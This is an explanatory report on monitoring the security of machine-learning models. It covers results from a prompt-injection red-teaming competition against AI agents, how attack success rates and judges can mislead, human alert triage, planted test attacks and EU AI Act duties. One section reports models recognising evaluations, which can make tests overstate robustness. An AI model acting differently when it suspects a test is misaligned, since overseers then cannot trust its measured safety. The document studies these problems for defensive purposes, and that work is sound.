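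Within one family, capability may be a better guide to robustness. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5%, Sonnet 4.5 1.0%, and Haiku 4.5, the smallest, 1.3%. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than capability, which would explain why the pattern is clearer among models from one developer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes that robustness did not follow capability uniformly, and suggests using such competitions to compare models before adopting one.

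Attack success rates also varied with the kind of work the agent did. Overall, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents that call tools, 3.1% on agents that operate a computer through its screen and 2.5% on coding agents. But attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded much more often when it used a screen (16.2%) than when it called tools (8.9%). A company that plans to let an agent use a screen should look for a rate measured in that setting.

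Attacks that beat a strong model tend to beat weaker ones too. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks on all the models, those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. A company that runs a second model as a backup therefore can't assume that the two fail independently. If attacks succeed 5% of the time against each, the chance that one attack beats both could be close to 5%, rather than the 0.25% found by multiplying the two rates.

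These models date from 2025, so their exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. Gray Swan has kept running the competition with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Repeating the competition keeps the attacks up to date, but the rate might fall between rounds because of harder scenarios or less skilled participants, as well as better models.

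### When two success rates can be compared

Even a single competition can produce very different numbers for the same model:

| What the rate counts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed every check | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action | about 16% | about 2% |
| Re-run attacks that had already beaten at least one model | 45% | 2.5% |
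| Targets broken at least once | 100% | 35% |

(The 2% follows from the published rates. About 24% of Opus's harmful actions also passed the check on its reply.) Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus in the top row and about three times as vulnerable in the bottom row. The bottom row matters more for most operators, because a deleted file is gone whether or not the agent's reply mentions it.

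The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it seemed to work. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, which counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and the tests must measure that quantity accurately. The paper identifies published comparisons that fail the first condition. In one, a new attack on a language model scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new attack had 392 tries at each request and the older one had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent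 tries.

They also sent ordinary harmful requests to the model Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with a setting that makes its answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. In an earlier comparison that also allowed about 50 tries, most specialised attacks on this model scored below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but repetition may explain some of those attacks' success.

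The test requests can also be poorly suited to measuring safety. One widely used set contains 160 requests that are supposed to violate AI companies' policies. Some ask for tips on using adult dating apps or an explanation of how adult websites charge their customers. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activity. A model that answers the others isn't necessarily unsafe, but each answer counts as a successful attack.

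A judge's errors can change a rate as much as the model does. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each, yet one system scores 46% and the other 60%. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them:

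| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes recognised | 76% | 90% |
| Failures wrongly counted as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

In an earlier study, judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

As with attack indicators, false positives matter most when true positives are rare. Suppose the true attack success rate is 0.5%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes. The measured rate is then about 1.4%, and most of the reported successes are false positives. A second model with a true rate of 1.5% would have a measured rate of about 2.3%. It is three times as vulnerable, but would look only about 1.6 times as vulnerable on the dashboard.

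If people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each model, they can estimate its errors and correct the rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

For system A above, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, the true value. The correction becomes unreliable when successes are rare, because a small error in the FPR can be as large as the success rate. Where possible, it is better to check the agent's actions with a program.

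A dashboard should also report results for different kinds of attack separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate tests for fixed jailbreaks, jailbreaks that develop over several messages, and prompt injection. Averaging such results would hide how well the model resists each kind of attack.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model, unlike an image classifier, may behave differently because someone is testing it. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. GPT-6 Astra already showed such signs often. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research saw them in 41.1% of samples when the model was reasoning at high effort.

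Suppose a model recognises 40% of tests and resists every attack in them, but 10% of attacks succeed otherwise. The measured attack success rate would be 6%, although real attacks would succeed 10% of the time. The gap could be much larger if the model recognised nearly all tests.

But signs that a model recognises a test don't show that its behaviour changed. The published findings mostly concern alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what it can conclude from them. The effect on prompt injection tests is less clear. A model that treats a suspicious email as a probable test might also resist a real attack that looks equally suspicious. In that case, a test would overstate robustness mainly against attacks that look more natural than the testers' own.

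Testers can look for a difference by running the same attack in an obviously artificial setting and in one copied from real work. If the attack succeeds much more often in the realistic setting, they should distrust the artificial one. Counting only the cases in which a model mentions a test in its reasoning will miss others, as the text readouts of internal activity showed. Testers also need to repeat ordinary attack tests on each new version. According to Mowshowitz, for example, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse during GPT-6.2's development and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse.

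### What the NIST proof establishes

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to stop a model from doing something prohibited. If that is right, a company can never finish securing a language model and has to keep searching for weaknesses. The advice to keep searching is sound, but the theorem is narrower than the announcement suggests.

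The main theorem of *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025; final version in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, May 2026) concerns a policy that blocks certain prompts. It states that for every checker, meaning a program that accepts a statement only when it receives a valid proof, there is a true statement about the blocked prompts that the checker can never verify. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, using the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits," which means that *x* has no short description.

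1. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true of some of them.
2. Now write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*, the program outputs that *x* and stops.
3. This program has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, and some code of fixed length. If *n* is 1,000,000 and the code takes 10,000 bits, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long.
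4. If the program ever stopped, it would have output an *x* that supposedly no program this short can output. So it never stops, and the checker never accepts a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

The argument assumes that the checker never accepts a false statement. It also assumes that a program can list the blocked prompts, since step 2 searches through them. The main theorem allows prompts of unlimited length, and a second theorem covers real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once.

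Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. That doesn't follow from the theorem, because the unprovable statement is about how briefly a program can describe a prompt, not about whether a filter blocks it. For example, a very simple filter can perfectly enforce a policy that blocks every prompt containing the word "firewall". The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies. Some of those prompts have no short description, and no checker can prove this, but the filter still blocks them all.

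Useful policies are harder to enforce because they concern meaning, and an attacker can express the same intention in countless ways. Vassilev also makes this argument, with examples of ambiguous requests. The argument and the results of Nasr and colleagues are good reason to expect that someone will get around a fixed filter. But the argument is based on experience and doesn't rule out every possible safeguard. If prompt length is limited, there are finitely many prompts, so a table could in principle hold the right decision for each one, although no company could ever build it.

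The theorem also doesn't show how common successful attacks are or how long it takes to find one. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such prompts, and that adding rules can make attacks harder because prompts that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. Some safeguards don't depend on recognising a bad prompt. If the company's agent has no permission to edit firewall rules, no wording in a web request can grant it. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) mentions this principle of least privilege among the measures organisations already use for agents.

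NIST recommends that companies keep looking for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly from successful attacks. The aim is to make an attack require more resources than the attacker has. Success rates alone don't measure those resources, so a dashboard could also show how many attempts and hours the company's testers needed to break each target. If testers still need only 20 minutes after the tenth guardrail update, the updates aren't yet achieving that aim.

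## Do the people watching notice attacks and respond well?

A warning on a dashboard is useful only if an operator notices it, judges it correctly, finds the cause and takes sensible action. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks on an organisation's computers, and from experiments in which people search images for rare objects. None of it comes from people using a machine-learning security dashboard during a real attack, so it is only indirect evidence of how a model's operators would perform. It suggests that trained people judge most individual alerts correctly, but that they often can't explain what triggered an alert and miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare.

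### Noticing an alert among thousands

Analysts usually see far more alerts than attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined four years of records from a US supercomputing centre with a nine-person security team. The centre's network monitoring tool produced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and 115 million in total. About 0.01% of these related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches something that has a legitimate explanation.

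Some alerts also come too late. In November 2021, an attacker got into one of the centre's servers through a misconfigured database and downloaded files to it two minutes later. The attacker then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords, setting off about 1,100 alerts. Network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in this period.

Too many alarms can cause alert fatigue, in which people trust and respond to alarms less. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners, of whom 14 said their tools often raised false alarms and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% figure is one analyst's estimate, from separate interviews with 21 practitioners at seven centres. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the false alarms were benign triggers.

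*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. This may be because they regarded alarms triggered by benign activity as correct, and so counted few as false.

Many drift alarms are also benign triggers, such as the one caused by the new video-call service. A more accurate drift detector would still raise that alarm, and the operator would need to know about the new service to dismiss it.

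People who monitor models have similar complaints. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi interviewed 13 practitioners for *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (2022). One said they would be "mad" if an alert woke them at midnight when there was no drift. Another asked how a monitoring tool would tell unusual drift from the normal weekend peak in an app's use. The interviewees' main concerns were drift, outliers, data integrity, performance and fairness, with no separate category for attacks. Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells monitoring tools, so the sample may not be typical.

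Better alert rules can reduce the workload. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules create much more work if they don't limit repeated alerts or don't separate successful attacks from failed ones. One security centre applied the paper's design principles and reduced its workload without losing coverage. Grouping a model's alerts by sender should help in the same way.

### Why people miss rare threats

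Even someone who opens every alert may miss an attack because nearly all the other alerts were harmless. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a threat fell from 50% to 1%. Professionals are affected too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

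When threats are rare, people could miss more of them because they get worse at recognising them, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. People became much readier to answer "absent" when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not consistently drop. For example, after weeks of false alarms, an analyst who used to escalate anything that looked 30% likely to be an attack might wait until it looked 70% likely.

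The true effect may be somewhat smaller than the average, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Most of the experiments had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, but alerts related to successful attacks were at least 200 times rarer in the supercomputing centre's records, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

A trained analyst's ability to spot threats can also start to decline in under 20 minutes of monitoring, according to *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*. Attackers can exploit this by flooding a security team with harmless signals before the real attack. Someone attacking the company's traffic classifier could do the same by sending odd but harmless flows until the operators stopped investigating them.

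### Would planted test cases help?

Airports use threat image projection to keep baggage screeners alert. The system adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and immediately notifies the screener if they spot it. Many countries require it, and screeners who score below a set standard for the month have to retrain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not.

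Becker and colleagues tested planted cases in four laboratory experiments. In one, 81 people searched for a T or an O among similar letters. A target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and the researchers added displays that always contained one. The added displays raised the detection rate in ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms.

Detection improved mostly for targets like the planted ones. One letter made up 80% of the planted targets, and its detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The rate for the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that this happened because planted cases drew people's attention towards items that resembled them.

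Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made people even more reluctant to report rare targets, but in Becker's experiment, people who got feedback on the planted cases detected more targets. The results probably differ because feedback on ordinary trials mostly confirms that nothing was there, while feedback on planted cases makes targets seem more common. A dashboard that tells operators each time an alert was false might therefore make them less vigilant.

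Planted attacks could work well in the company's alert queue. Suppose an operator reviews 200 alerts a day and two are real attacks. Adding 20 planted attacks a day would raise the share of attacks from 1% to 10%, for about 10% more work. After five days, the operator would have reviewed 100 planted attacks. If they had caught 80, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, give or take about eight percentage points.

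The company would need to keep planted attacks out of the training data and reveal them before anyone blocked a real customer. It would also need to vary them, since practice with padded packets might not help an operator notice model extraction. Attacks that show up only as a trend over several weeks wouldn't appear in an alert queue, but the company could replay a recorded one on a copy of the dashboard.

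*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image, which is evidence against relying on planted cases alone. Nobody seems to have tested either method on people who monitor machine-learning models.

### Judging whether an alert is real

False alarms may slow people down more than they impair judgement. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked 52 volunteers, recruited mainly from university computing courses, to review 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

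| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of real attacks escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Median share of escalations that were right | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The drop in the second row is mostly due to the second group seeing a larger share of false alarms, rather than to worse judgement. On average, the first group escalated 78% of real attacks and roughly 20% of false alarms. At the same rates, someone with seven real attacks and 43 false alarms would escalate about five real attacks and eight false alarms, so about 39% of their escalations would be real attacks. The second group's average was 42%. Both groups judged about three quarters of all alarms correctly.

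The extra time is harder to dismiss. The second group's mean detection rate was 69%, against 78% for the first group. The difference was not statistically significant, but each person in the second group saw only seven attacks, so the experiment may also have missed a real drop in detection.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security centre 30 minutes to judge six cases from the centre's past alarms. The analysts had their usual tools and had to explain each decision.

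| What caused the alarm | Real threat? | Right decisions, out of 12 | Right explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | No | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' network connections | No | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's control server | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | No | 9 | 2 |
| Unstable Wi-Fi connection | No | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script | Yes | 10 | 4 |

The analysts made the right decision 83% of the time, whereas answering "false alarm" every time would have scored 67%. Of the 24 decisions about real threats, four were wrong and one was left blank. Some of the right answers may themselves be uncertain. For example, a footnote describes the Windows case as "a true alarm" because that machine should never have sent such traffic.

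### Finding the cause

Only about 39% of the explanations gave the real cause. Moosmann and colleagues rejected answers that merely repeated the alarm's name or said everything looked normal. They concluded that analysts often relied on intuition, though the time limit may have led some to write less than they knew. The exercise banned AI tools, which the centre did not normally use, so analysts with an AI assistant might have done better or worse.

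Experience and confidence poorly predicted which analysts could explain an alarm. One analyst finished in 18 minutes and was very confident, but did not check the detailed fields and had one of the three lowest scores. The best analysts compared several log fields with the centre's database of its own machines. Others complained that information was missing when it was nearly always in the logs or the database.

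Sometimes analysts lack the information they need. One told Alahmadi and colleagues about a surge of unusual traffic that the networking team, at the next desks, could not explain. Somebody had installed a new security tool without telling the analysts. A model's operator could likewise waste hours after an unannounced retraining or change to a filter. Listing recent changes beside each alert would take little work and would probably help more than another explanation view, since people often trust such views without understanding them.

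The high rate of correct decisions may understate how much finding the cause matters when a model is under attack. An operator who correctly senses that a drift alarm is serious still needs to know the cause before deciding whether to retrain the model, because retraining on poisoned data could make things worse.

### Acting on what they find

Security teams can ignore a correct warning. In 2013, attackers stole customers' card data from the US retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new $1.6 million security system detected the malware and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which ignored it. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off. Many security teams avoid automatic responses because responding to a false alarm could disrupt the business.

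Operators may also lack the authority to act. An analyst at a firm that monitors other companies' networks said the firm could notify its customers but not shut anything down. A company that runs a model should decide in advance who may block a sender, switch to an older version or take the model offline.

Speed matters too. At the supercomputing centre, the security team detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day, but investigations took 53 days on average. The attacker in the database case needed only two minutes to start downloading files. Operators may therefore have to limit the damage before they know the cause, preferably with steps they can easily reverse, such as slowing a suspicious account. Interviewees in Shergadwala and colleagues' study wanted monitoring tools to suggest actions such as retraining but leave the decision to people.

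In *Trustworthy AI in practice*, Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024) questioned 34 AI practitioners about transparency, fairness, security and privacy. Half said their team had found a problem and not fixed it. Of the 12 who answered a follow-up question, seven said the fix would have taken too long and six said it would probably have made the system perform worse. The survey doesn't give separate figures for security, but security defences often make models perform worse too. Adversarial training, for example, usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

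### One trust score or several panels?

Some designers may want to combine all the panels into a single trust score. Suppose the company gives accuracy, input stability, attack indicators and robustness each a score out of 100, then averages them:

| Situation | Accuracy | Input stability | Attack indicators | Robustness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 95 | 98 | 99 | 80 | 93 |
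| New video-call service | 95 | 38 | 99 | 80 | 78 |
| Retraining weakens the model | 95 | 98 | 99 | 20 | 78 |

The average is the same for a harmless change and a serious loss of robustness. Showing the lowest score instead would expose the weak model, but the dashboard would also turn red whenever traffic changed. Either way, someone chooses the weights and scales, and an operator who sees only the final score can't check them.

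If 20 independent panels each raise a false alarm on 1% of days, at least one will do so on 18% of days. An operator watching separate panels may also overlook a combination of weak signals, such as slight drift and a few more near-identical queries from the same senders, when neither triggers an alarm on its own.

Neither the studies of analysts and practitioners described above nor Ottun's tests of SPATIAL compared these designs. Shergadwala and colleagues' interviewees asked for adjustable levels of detail and for charts that put model and business measurements on the same time scale. These preferences suggest showing a short summary with the separate readings behind it, but they are not evidence that operators would catch more attacks that way.

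### When a measure becomes a target

Some security centres judge analysts by how many tickets they close, according to Alahmadi and colleagues. Making this number a target can make it a poor measure of their work (Goodhart's law), because analysts can close more tickets by dismissing alerts without investigating them. Suppose dismissing an alert takes one minute and investigating one takes 30. In an eight-hour shift, an analyst who investigates ten alerts and dismisses the rest closes 190 tickets. An analyst who dismisses every alert closes 480 and looks two and a half times as productive.

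The company could instead reward operators for catching planted attacks, but the operators might then learn to recognise the planted ones. It would be safer to use the results to decide who needs training, and to change the attacks often.

People also tend to track what is easy to measure. The practitioners surveyed by Baldassarre and colleagues mostly looked for problems by computing metrics, learning from user feedback and examining the model's inputs, and the method they used least was generating adversarial samples. The sample was small and recruited through personal contacts, but the result fits the other evidence that attacks get little attention in everyday monitoring. A team that monitors this way could have a full dashboard and still not know whether padding a few packets would defeat its classifier.

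The same practitioners rated a tool for monitoring a model after release as the most valuable of the tools proposed for addressing problems. It would help with security only if someone also ran the attacks needed to fill in its robustness panel.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Three of its articles bear on dashboards:

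- Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on its answers.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples.
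- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after it goes on the market, and to check that it still complies with the law.

None of these articles names a robustness metric or sets a minimum score. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to use formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust, but not how robust a particular product has to be.

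The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so providers should check which date now applies to their system. The company's traffic classifier would probably not be high-risk because, under the Act's introduction, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

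Article 14 also does not specify how a provider should show that oversight works in practice. A list of dashboard features would show that operators have the tools to detect anomalies, but a provider would need something like planted attacks to measure how often operators detect them.
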